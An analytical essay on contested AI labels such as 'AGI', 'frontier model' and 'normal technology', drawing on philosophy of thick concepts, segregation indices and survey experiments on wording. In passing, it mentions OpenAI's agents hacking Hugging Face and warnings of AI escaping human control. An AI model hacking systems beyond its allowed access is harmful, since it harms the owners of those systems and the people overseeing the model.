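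This argument has some merit. To Narayanan and Kapoor, the sentence "people can control advanced AI" means that audits, monitoring and limits on access will be enough. Someone who expects superintelligence assumes that it would get around all of these, so she takes the sentence to mean that the AI's goals will match people's, and she finds that claim reckless. Neither can judge the other's use of the sentence without knowing the other's wider beliefs about AI.

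But the same guide contains a good example of the opposite. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, published a forecast called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. People with opposed worldviews had assessed the two parts of the forecast separately and agreed about both. The result, which a single verdict on the whole forecast would have hidden, even fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its social effects.

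The worldview defense justifies reading a sentence as its author meant it before testing it, but not skipping the test. Claims that support each other are easy to misread one at a time. They are also easy to protect from contrary evidence, because a supporter can always explain a failure in one claim by pointing to another.

### Words with two meanings

The writers who want to drop labels worry less about misreading than about who gains from it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) starts from polysemy, which is when one word has several related meanings. This is usually innocent, but it becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from different listeners taking the word in different senses. The paper coins "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined term to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the technical one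 to fall back on.

One of their examples is "agent". In everyday life an agent acts on its own initiative, deliberates and can be blamed. In computer science the word has long meant only a program that chooses actions in response to inputs. LaCroix and colleagues describe a typical "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google, however, describes its agents as pursuing goals and showing "reasoning, planning, and memory". Journalists then write headlines asking who is to blame when AI agents make mistakes. A company can use the everyday meaning to sell its product and, if somebody objects that software can't be responsible for anything, reply that it only ever meant the loop.

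LaCroix and colleagues accept that a researcher who talks this way may sincerely mean only the loop. They still hold her responsible if she could foresee that the public would hear more, and they don't think scare quotes or a footnote excuse her. This standard is reasonable, since a builder who leaves a hole in the pavement is responsible even if he didn't want anybody to fall in. But it makes "strategic" an odd choice of word, because most readers will take it to mean that somebody had a plan. "Glosslighting" is an even odder choice, and is itself a pretty good example of what the paper defines. It evokes gaslighting, which many people think of as deliberate psychological abuse, but LaCroix and colleagues explain in a footnote that neither has to be intentional and that the psychology behind them is probably different.

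They also cite some evidence of a motive. A study by Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might benefit from marketing to these people. So a company may profit from confusion. But this doesn't establish how much of the confusion comes from words like "agent" and how much comes from demonstrations, advertising and the software's ability to talk.

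LaCroix and colleagues propose plain technical language as the remedy. They quote the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in the 1970s about "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND. He advised programmers to call it something like G0034 and then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood. This is excellent advice for naming code, but it is less useful for warning the public. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, describing each agent as "a loop that generates text and calls other software" would have been accurate but would have told people almost nothing about the danger.

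AGI fits this account only loosely, because glosslighting needs a narrow meaning to fall back on, and Brockman fell back on a "spiritual concept", which was vaguer than what he had started with. AGI seems closer to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word so indeterminate that people with quite different demands can unite behind it. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish glosslighting from empty signifiers.

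### A goal that everyone can share

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) worry about this same uniting effect. Their International Conference on Machine Learning paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | An example from the paper |
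|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | News stories and advertisements that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Saying that a model has "imagination" because it links objects to a wider visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Definitions of "universal intelligence" |
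| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects a goal that has little merit | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | A promise that the machine will do everything postpones deciding what it should do | Papers that praise "generality" and never define it |
| Normalized exclusion | The people affected, and experts from other fields, have no say | OpenAI and Microsoft's private definition of AGI by its profits |

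Generality debt is the most original of these. Programmers incur technical debt when they take a shortcut now that creates extra work later. A laboratory that promises a general machine can similarly put off saying which tasks matter and whom the machine is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight things that researchers mean by generality, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The eight include handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data and coping with data that the model never saw in training.

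They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They credit *Levels of AGI* with doing some of this well, and they admit that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But people like AGI as a goal largely because it unifies the field, and a unifying goal is hard to combine with many specific ones. They also doubt that any definition, however careful, can remove the associations that "intelligence" and "general" have for the public.

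Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they argue from examples and don't measure how much of the damage is due to the word "AGI". Some of it clearly isn't, since researchers would chase benchmark scores without the term because high scores bring money and reputation. Their proposed substitute is also weak. If the field must have a single overarching goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". OpenAI and its fiercest critics would all endorse that goal, so it is an example of the illusion of consensus. They would have people decide through democratic deliberation what counts as a benefit. That is reasonable, but people could decide what counts as AGI the same way.

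### "A means to avoid accountability"

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that people mostly define AGI to suit their own business arrangements or the mystique of a fringe ideology. They call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and "a means to avoid accountability" for executives who collect billions in private and public money.

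Their clearest example is a remark by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They report him saying that people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. A company that burns gas to run its data centers can be asked about its emissions today, but Schmidt's answer postpones the question until AGI arrives, and nobody can say when that will be. *The AGI Mythology* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the related charge that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine is going to solve everything, building it comes before any other use of the money.

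*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) also explains why vagueness would be profitable. Ordinary hype is short-lived because a narrowly defined product, such as insulin, leaves little room for excuses and it is hard to recover from a failure. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some unspecified time, so it can't fail on any particular day and can keep attracting investment for years. This describes the years before September 2026 rather well, but it fits that month's announcements less well, because people can check a claim that AGI has already arrived by looking for the promised abundance.

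None of this shows that companies would be held more accountable if they stopped saying "AGI". Schmidt could have said that "advanced AI" would solve climate change, and the claim would have been just as convenient. Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. That is plausible, but companies in many industries oppose state laws, and most do so without appealing to anything like AGI.

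Hanna and Bender end by advising readers to ask anyone who talks about the promise or threat of AGI which social problems that person wants to paper over. The question only makes sense if the person wants to hide such problems, and a worried nurse who has read about AGI in the newspaper doesn't.

### The same charge against "normal"

A label that plays AI down can attract the same criticism. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, makes it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a November talk in a California State University series on AI in education. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor published a book called *AI Snake Oil* in 2024 and were calling AI normal the next year. She asks whether AI had started to work as advertised (she thinks not) or people had merely got used to the fraud.

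Her main objection is that "normal" also implies a story, in which AI is the latest in a long line of technologies that always move toward progress and people can only adjust. She wants to examine the word in terms of power, and draws on the historian David Noble, who argued in *Forces of Production* that engineers are not independent agents of progress. He thought that posing as such shields them from political scrutiny while they serve the companies and government agencies that pay for their work.

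Watters grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the label to push back against hype and predictions of doom, and says that her reading may be unfair. It is unfair in one respect, because she takes "normal" to mean mundane and to imply that people can only adjust, and the 2025 guide rejects both ideas. But the guide also says in a heading that "reaping AI's benefits" will take hard work and painful choices, which assumes that everyone wants those benefits. A teacher who would like her school to refuse AI altogether may fairly feel that the label leaves out the question of whether to use AI at all.

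Critics have accused nearly every side of using language that serves those in power. They say companies do this by promising AGI, and skeptics do it by calling AI normal. According to the AI Now Institute, people who warn that AI could destroy humanity do it too, because their warnings make the products sound powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China. All of these charges may contain some truth, but if every label serves somebody, pointing this out doesn't help anyone choose between labels.

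### An interested party can be right

People who sell AI profit from their claims about it, which is a reason to check those claims, but they may well be true. In June 2025 Hanna and Bender listed "doing science autonomously" among the tasks that people wrongly expect of a program that predicts words. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's internal model produced a proposed Navier–Stokes solution. The executives who had promised that AI would do science had a large financial stake in that promise, but it was still a better forecast than their critics'.

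Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book at the end of their article, and Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book. This is not a reason to discount their arguments.

A speaker's interest in a claim matters most when nobody can check it. As the AGI Society complained, Brockman and Jensen Huang gave people no way to check theirs. Listeners then have only the speaker's word, which they can reasonably discount if the speaker profits from the claim. They can also ask how the speaker defines the label, which works equally well whether or not the speaker is honest.

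### How near is the Bay Area?

The other reply is that a vague word needn't be a trick. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. It is a clear destination from far away, and its exact borders matter only as you approach. Somebody setting out from Boston doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz counts. For most of the term's history, researchers were similarly far from AGI, and the term was precise enough for their purpose of distinguishing a machine with broad abilities from one that could only filter spam.

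Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from almost the same picture but draws the opposite conclusion. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In her view, the vagueness was fine while AGI was far off, just as people can talk about love or justice without defining them. But AI now meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others'. Because its abilities are so uneven, it may meet one definition years before it meets the next. She notes that serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least ten years away. When someone uses the word now, some listeners will think of a chatbot with a search engine and others of a machine that could run civilization without us.

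Irving's comparison supports her more than it supports keeping the word. A driver who has reached Oakland and still gives her destination as "the Bay Area" is no help to the person reading the map. Toner suggests naming the street, so to speak. People who expect AI to change everything at some point should say which milestone will do it and why:

- AI that does all of AI research, which could set off very rapid progress;
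- AI as adaptable as a person, which could cause huge and permanent job losses;
- AI that no longer needs people for its energy or chips, and could therefore do without us.

Each of these combines a description with a prediction, and a listener can dispute either. She thinks "superintelligence" is still distant enough to be a useful word for machines far beyond today's. President Trump has made it harder to use the word that way by applying it to all AI.

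Dropping a word also has a drawback, as the case of torture shows, because other people can go on using it. If careful researchers all stop saying "AGI", Brockman and Huang will decide what it means. That matters less now that Microsoft's contract no longer depends on the word, and replacing it with Toner's milestones seems worthwhile. "Frontier model", by contrast, is a legal term. Critics who dislike its associations with conquest can avoid saying it, but a California developer whose model crosses the threshold still has to publish the report. Anyone who thinks the category covers the wrong models will have to argue about the definition, which means using the term.

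## Can a claim that uses a value-laden label be tested fairly?

Toner suggests naming a milestone, but someone still has to find out whether a given model has reached it. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this impartially when the label contains a value judgement. If they are right, OpenAI's president and one of his critics could look at the same test results for GPT-6 Astra and disagree about whether the label applies, simply because they want different things from AI.

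Risjord and colleagues set out the reasoning behind this doubt in order to reject it:

1. A thick concept blends description and evaluation, and nobody can cleanly separate them.
2. If a concept blends them, anyone who wants to justify a claim that uses the concept has to appeal to its values.
3. So the justification of any such claim rests partly on values.

If claims that use value-laden labels couldn't be tested fairly, people who think residential segregation is harmless could dismiss a finding that a city is hypersegregated, because the finding would depend on values they don't hold. Every unwelcome result would be "fake news", as Risjord and colleagues put it. Scientists could avoid this problem by giving up thick concepts, but then they couldn't study much of what the public cares about.

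Risjord and colleagues accept the first premise and deny the second. The first premise is doubtful for most working definitions of AI labels, because an outsider could apply them from wage figures or a count of operations. If people can test claims about hypersegregation impartially, claims that use AI labels ought to be easier to test that way.

### From a loose idea to a number

The reply depends on three levels that political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described in 2001. A background concept is the loose everyday idea, with all its conflicting meanings. A systematized concept is a precise definition that picks out part of that idea. An indicator is a procedure for checking whether something meets the definition.

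In 1928, T. J. Woofter had only the background concept of segregation, so he drew two maps of each city. One marked the areas where most residents were Black, and the other had a dot for every hundred Black residents. Later researchers would say the maps showed two different things, evenness and concentration. By the 1980s there were about 20 competing indices. Massey and Denton found that these fell into five groups, or dimensions, and chose a preferred index for each. They defined hypersegregation as a score of at least 0.6 on four of the five dimensions.

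A study needs to use one definition of a concept at a time, or readers won't know what its claims mean. It can still use several indicators, just as a nurse can take a temperature with two thermometers. The definition determines what would make a claim true, and the indicators provide evidence about whether it is true.

The usual indicator of evenness is the dissimilarity index:

*D* = ½ × Σ |*x*ᵢ/*X* − *y*ᵢ/*Y*|

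Here *x*ᵢ is the number of Black residents in census tract *i* (a neighborhood of a few thousand people), and *X* is the number in the whole metropolitan area. *y*ᵢ and *Y* are the corresponding numbers for white residents. An imaginary town might have three tracts, 1,000 Black residents and 4,000 white residents.

| Tract | Black residents | White residents | Share of all Black residents | Share of all white residents | Difference |
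|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 700 | 500 | 70% | 12.5% | 57.5 points |
| Center | 200 | 1,500 | 20% | 37.5% | 17.5 points |
| South | 100 | 2,000 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The differences add up to 115 points, and half of that is 57.5, so the town's *D* is 0.575, just short of 0.6. This means 575 of the 1,000 Black residents would have to leave North for every tract to have the same mix as the town.

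### Counting hypersegregated cities

In *Hypersegregation in the twenty-first century*, Wilkes and Iceland (2004) used 2000 census data to test whether four minorities were hypersegregated from white Americans. They calculated 19 indices to spot any result peculiar to one index, then chose one for each of the five dimensions of segregation. Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, and in six of these they scored above 0.6 on all five dimensions. Hispanic residents were hypersegregated in two areas, and Asian and Native American residents in none.

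Risjord and colleagues look for values at three points in this test. Wilkes and Iceland chose their indices because they were easy to interpret and had worked well in earlier research. The census takers who supplied the data weren't using the concept of hypersegregation, and the remaining step was arithmetic. Risjord and colleagues also argue that values *ought* to stay out of the test. A researcher's hatred of segregation makes no difference if it leads her to the most reliable index, which she should have chosen anyway, and it makes her results worse if it leads her to a less reliable one.

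This argument is good as long as the indices differ only in reliability. Quinn and Pawasarat (2002), in *Racial Integration in Urban America*, objected that the dissimilarity index treats the even dispersal of Black residents as the goal. They pointed to Black Americans' housing preferences and to the elections they had won in majority-Black cities, and denied any consensus in favor of dispersal. They preferred to look at racial mixing block by block. Goering, in *Segregation, Race, and Bias*, a review for the Census Bureau, called their work flawed and biased. He noted that it began with concern about Milwaukee's place near the top of the segregation rankings. He also complained that a single census can't distinguish a stable mixed neighborhood from one that white residents are leaving, as they had left about half of the country's integrated neighborhoods during the 1990s.

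Quinn and Pawasarat object mostly to the definition of segregation. A person can accept that Milwaukee scores very high for unevenness without wanting its residents spread evenly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Racial and Ethnic Residential Segregation in the United States* (2002) allowed for this by declining to argue that segregation was "a more serious problem in one area than another".

But part of the objection does apply to the indicator. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measurement of Segregation by the U.S. Bureau of the Census*, the index doesn't change when Black families move from a nearly all-Black tract to a more mixed one, if both have a larger Black share than the city as a whole. Someone who worries mainly about isolation would call that move progress. Risjord and colleagues could answer that isolation is a separate dimension with its own index. That is true of segregation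 only because Massey and Denton had already separated isolation from what this index measures.

The score also depends on where the neighborhood boundaries are drawn. *Do measures matter?* compares segregation scores for American metropolitan areas under several definitions of a neighborhood, and the scores are higher when the neighborhoods are smaller. Suppose a planner splits North into one neighborhood with 650 Black and 100 white residents and another with 50 Black and 400 white residents. The town's score rises from 0.575 to 0.625, which crosses the threshold, although nobody has moved. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could draw the boundaries to produce it. The simplest protection is to use census tracts.

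Massey's work on segregation is the best evidence that people with strong values can keep them out of this test. He said in Princeton University's *Hypersegregated cities face tough road to change* (2015) that these cities are where "our most severe problems of urban poverty" take root. Yet Massey and Tannen (2015), in *A Research Note on Trends in Black Hypersegregation*, reported that the number of hypersegregated areas had fallen from 40 in 1970 to 21 in 2010. Readers can check this work without sharing Massey's politics or having any opinion about segregation. For example, the scores printed for three of the 21 areas (Kansas City, Mobile and Winston-Salem) reach the threshold on only two or three dimensions, although the definition requires four. There may be a good explanation for this discrepancy.

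### What a definition rules out

Alexandrova points out that values affect a test's results even when nobody cheats, because a definition limits what researchers can find. Psychologists who define well-being as satisfaction with life can't find that someone who complains constantly is doing well. Defining it as pleasant feeling rules out a tortured artist, however eagerly she endorses her life. Similarly, a minority confined to a dozen scattered suburbs can't count as hypersegregated under Massey and Denton's definition, because it would be neither central nor clustered.

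A different definition can give a very different count. *Racial Segregation in the 2000 Census* (Glaeser and Vigdor 2001) used "hypersegregated" for any metropolitan area with a dissimilarity index above 0.6, whatever its scores on the other dimensions. It counted 74 such areas, while Wilkes and Iceland counted 29 from the same census. The definition doesn't explain the whole gap, because Glaeser and Vigdor also compared Black residents with everyone else and not only with white residents. Under their definition, a city can score above 0.6 even if most of its Black residents' neighbors aren't Black. In one of their own examples, 5% of a city's residents are Black, all of them live in neighborhoods that are 20% Black, and the city scores 0.79.

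Alexandrova therefore rejects the rule that moral and political values must never affect which claims scientists accept. Under the narrower rule she prefers, researchers first make all their value decisions about measures, methods and how much evidence to require, and no further moral or political values should then influence whether they accept the claim. She thinks this rule may well be necessary, but it does nothing to prevent a bad definition. Her three rules about openness and consultation are meant to prevent that.

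Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, goes further and argues that value judgements can sometimes be evidence. The philosopher Heather Douglas denies this, arguing that "wishing does not make it so". Lewens replies that a decent ethical argument isn't a wish. For example, a scientist defending an experiment on rats can cite the vaccine's benefits and the mildness of the suffering, but not her own boredom.

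His main example comes from conservation biology, where Frankham and colleagues asked in 2012 which definition of "species" would do the most for conservation. Under one definition, a species is a population that is recognizably distinct and shares a line of descent. Small, isolated populations become distinct by chance, so many of them would count as separate species. Conservationists would then hesitate to bring in mates from elsewhere, even when inbreeding threatened a population's survival. Frankham and colleagues argued for defining a species by the ability to interbreed, partly because they expected the first definition to harm wildlife.

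Lewens is right that this is a disciplined use of values in a scientific paper. But the paper's conclusion is about which definition to adopt. Once biologists have adopted one, whether two populations can interbreed doesn't depend on how much anyone values wildlife. Lewens says much the same about Covid. English health officials at first counted every death after a positive test, because they thought an undercount would be worse than an overcount, and later counted only deaths within 28 days of one. Choosing between these rules took a value judgement, but once officials have chosen, the claim that there were thirty Covid deaths in a month doesn't need another.

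So they can all accept that values help determine the definition and that the test that follows can be impartial. They still disagree about whether choosing the definition is part of science, but that hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived. Alexandrova's claim that value choices keep coming up, all the way down to the details of the procedure, matters more. If so, researchers may not finish making those choices until very late.

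### Where values should stop for AGI and frontier models

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, recommends the same levels for testing AI systems. To measure how much demeaning text a system produces, for example, testers would first choose which social groups to consider, then list patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease, and only then train people to count those patterns. If developers skip the explicit definition, their choices about meaning are hidden in the test, where hardly anyone except a machine-learning researcher can challenge them.

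| Level | AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | Frontier model, in California's law | Do values belong here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | A machine as capable as a person, which people long for or dread | The most advanced AI, which may be dangerous | Yes, since they are why anyone cares |
| Systematized concept | Matches a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted abilities | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, stated openly |
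| Indicator | Particular questions and a marking scheme | Training logs, or an estimate from the model's size and data | Only in deciding which errors are worse |

A reader who thinks hearing matters less than reasoning can fairly object to the definition's ten equal weights, but she shouldn't mark the reasoning questions more generously. Likewise, an official who thinks a company is reckless may lobby for a lower threshold, but he may not add operations to the company's total.

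The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is much harder to test impartially, because nobody has finished the middle level. Imagine that a model outperforms professionals on 48 of 100 tasks. Its developer then decides that six of the tasks the model lost aren't economically valuable. The model has now won 48 of 94, or 51%, and counts as AGI. Each exclusion might be reasonable, but the developer made a value judgement after seeing how it would change the result. Anderljung and colleagues' definition of a frontier model leaves a similar gap, since a tester has to decide which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous".

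The levels also matter for complaints about legal thresholds. The EU's threshold is only an indicator of "high-impact capabilities", so a developer who shows that its model lacks them has evidence that the threshold is wrong in this case. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so the same evidence can't take a model out of the category. It can only show that legislators might have chosen a better definition.

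Hypersegregation is a favorable example for Risjord and colleagues because the Census Bureau collected the data for other purposes and sociologists had debated the indices for decades. AI companies, by contrast, often test their own models, sometimes with tests they wrote themselves. A model can also learn published test questions during training, a problem that census data doesn't have.

### How much evidence to ask for

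Even with a finished definition and honest markers, a test rarely gives certainty, so someone must decide how much evidence is enough. In the 1950s Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on values, and Heather Douglas has since revived the argument, which philosophers call inductive risk. Lewens gives the example of a stretch of coast that may collapse into the sea within five years. Families will leave their homes for nothing if a scientist wrongly says it will collapse, and people may be hurt if she wrongly says it won't. How sure she should be before giving either answer depends on how bad each mistake would be, as it did for Nagel's experimenter with the suspect medicine.

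The formula for Maria and Tom's law works here too. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from missing a real crossing. It makes sense to treat a threshold as crossed when the probability that it has been is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model can break into well-protected systems by itself. A false alarm would cause a month's delay. If a miss would be 19 times as bad, the company should add safeguards whenever the chance is above 5%, so it should add them now. Suppose the testers also think there is a 20% chance that the model is AGI under a contract like OpenAI's old one with Microsoft. Wrongly declaring AGI would deprive a partner of a lot of money. If that would be nine times as bad as waiting when the model is AGI, the cutoff is 90%, and nobody should declare AGI yet. The numbers are invented, but the example shows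 why a single announcement that "AGI is here" is a poor basis for several decisions. OpenAI's charter, for instance, required only better-than-even odds, while its 2025 agreement with Microsoft required verification by a panel.

None of these consequences is evidence about the model. The misery of moving house doesn't change how likely a cliff is to fall, which is why Douglas calls this role for values "indirect". Testers could therefore report the 20% and leave the decision to the people who would suffer the consequences.

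That is good practice, but Douglas argues that values also affect the choice of methods. Testers who give a model one attempt at a hacking problem will miss some dangerous models, but allowing a thousand attempts and a few hints will raise more false alarms. Testers have to choose how many attempts and hints to allow before they have any percentage to report, just as the English officials had to choose how to count Covid deaths. They can at least say which mistake their method is more likely to produce. Even labels with no evaluative content require such choices. A developer whose estimate is 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, give or take 5%, still has to decide whether to treat its model as a frontier model.

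### Two groups of markers

An experiment could largely settle whether claims that use value-laden AI labels can be tested fairly. The organizers would write down a definition of AGI, the tasks, the marking scheme and the required evidence before anyone saw a result. They would then recruit two groups of qualified markers, one that wants AGI soon and one that wants it banned. Both groups would mark the same answers, some by models and some by human professionals, without knowing which were which.

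If markers agreed across the two groups about as often as they agreed within each group, Risjord and colleagues would be right about that definition. If the enthusiasts kept passing models' answers that the opponents failed, the organizers would first have to clarify the marking scheme and try again, because a vague scheme could produce the same gap. Only a gap that remained after several such attempts would support the blending argument. The markers would probably agree about mathematics but might well disagree about whether a model had comforted a dying patient as well as a good nurse would.

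The organizers should also repeat the test with different sets of tasks, as Wilkes and Iceland did with their indices, to see whether the verdict depends on which set they use. The same design would work for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". California's definition of a frontier model doesn't need this design, because two accountants with opposing politics should get the same number of operations from the same training logs.

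## Do labels change what people want done?

Most people who hear that a company has built a "frontier model" or reached "AGI" never see a definition of the term or the criteria for applying it, so the label affects them mainly through what the word brings to mind. Smuggling recommendations into labels is a serious problem if those associations substantially change what people want governments to do, but much less of a worry if they have almost no effect, even though the labels may still be untidy.

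No published experiment seems to have tested whether the labels "AGI", "transformative AI", "frontier model", "normal technology" or "superintelligence" change what people want done. Researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups the same facts, change only the label, and ask each group what should be done. Existing experiments change other words or whole messages.

### Changing only the wording

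The cleanest test of AI terms predates ChatGPT. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Participants learned nothing else about the software. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 18% in ratings of competence and 11% in ratings of complexity. People considered "artificial intelligence" more humanlike and harder to control than a "computer program".

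Some of this is unsurprising, because a robot and an algorithm are different things. The same people also rated the software against a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the term used for the software made no significant difference to their ratings.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about an employee called Chris. In one version, a machine evaluated his work from recordings of his phone calls, and in the other, it assigned him a maintenance job. Within each version, only the machine's name varied. On a seven-point scale, the average fairness rating for evaluating Chris ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 depending on the name, and "algorithm" generally did better than "artificial intelligence". For assigning him a job, the range was only 5.56 to 5.91. The machine's task affected the ratings more than its name did. A longer set of seven questions about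 the fairness of the procedure showed no effect of the name. Langer and colleagues suggest that wording effects may average out over several questions, which is a reason to distrust polls that ask only one question.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the common complaint that describing AI as if it were a person misleads the public. American adults read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. The articles came in two versions with different wording, so that what nobody understands is how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it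 will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "there is an effect" and "there is no effect". When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. With 815 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

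To check that one reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers had 97 participants read articles about AI catastrophes instead. These readers became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society (the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change). They also lost some confidence in safety testing, though that result is weaker than it looks because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading. Oddly, the study found no clear evidence that they became more worried about losing control of AI.

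Two other experiments also found little effect. In one, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people humanlike or plain descriptions of fictitious AI products. Overall, the humanlike descriptions did not lead people to trust the products more. Emily Bender, a prominent critic of humanlike language about AI, co-wrote the paper, so the researchers were probably not hoping for this result.

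In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The label didn't change how much participants blamed the AI in three scenarios or how willing they were overall to accept the technology. People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more inclined to agree that such systems care about our well-being. But the guidelines they read said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so the definition rather than the label may have caused this difference.

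These experiments suggest that a word can change what people picture without changing most of their judgments. None of them tested which policy people would choose.

### Changing the whole message

Longer messages have clearer effects. Some critics say that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short summaries about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

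The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. The second experiment also included questions about AI policy, but the article reports results only for beliefs about risks and benefits.

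A headline about machines escaping human control makes a claim and gives the reader something to fear, so its effect on her is not a label effect. If she becomes more worried, the claim may have persuaded her. She could have disputed that claim, whereas a label can smuggle in a recommendation without stating anything to dispute. To show that a label does this, an experimenter has to keep the claims the same and change only the word.

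*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk had the least. The findings are useful to campaigners, as intended, but the study compared topics rather than different names for the same topic.

Politicians who oppose regulation often say that America is in a race with China. The best direct test of that argument, now fairly old, is in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the survey report *Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang and Dafoe (2019). Some participants read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common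 humanity. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, a 27% reduction in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. It is hard to say why, because Hawking's version also warned of war. Everyone in the experiment, including people who read no article, had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning", so we can't tell from the results what effect the phrase "arms race" has.

Recent polls suggest that the race argument doesn't persuade most people. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if they might give China the lead. But the poll didn't ask a random half of respondents the same question without mentioning China, so we can't tell from it how much the mention reduced support. The effect may also differ by party, since Republicans in the poll opposed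 AI regulation more than Democrats did.

The options a poll offers can affect its results more than its vocabulary does. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about banning a local data center. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% chose it when the alternative came with safeguards. These answers are consistent because the alternatives differed, but a campaigner could quote either figure as "support for a ban".

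### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Researchers have studied the labels "global warming" and "climate change" for much longer than AI labels. For *"Global warming" or "climate change"?* (2011), Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans in 2009 about one or the other, chosen at random. Among Republicans, 44.0% thought global warming was real, while 60.2% thought climate change was. The wording made little difference among Democrats, with 86.9% believing in global warming and 86.4% in climate change. The gap between the parties was 42.9 points for "global warming" and 26.2 for "climate change".

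This well-known effect is large, but it may be partly due to the questions' descriptions, which changed along with the label. The "global warming" question described the world's temperature as "going up", while the "climate change" question described it as "changing". A Republican who believed that temperatures rise and fall naturally could say no to the first and yes to the second without contradiction.

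*Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Surveys* (2014) reports a similar result from a 2012 experiment with 2,041 Republicans and Democrats. The term "global warming" again made Republicans less likely to believe in the phenomenon, and it made members of both parties perceive less agreement among scientists. Its effect on policy views was rather fragile, since Republicans became less supportive of limiting greenhouse gases only when that question came straight after the one about whether the phenomenon was real.

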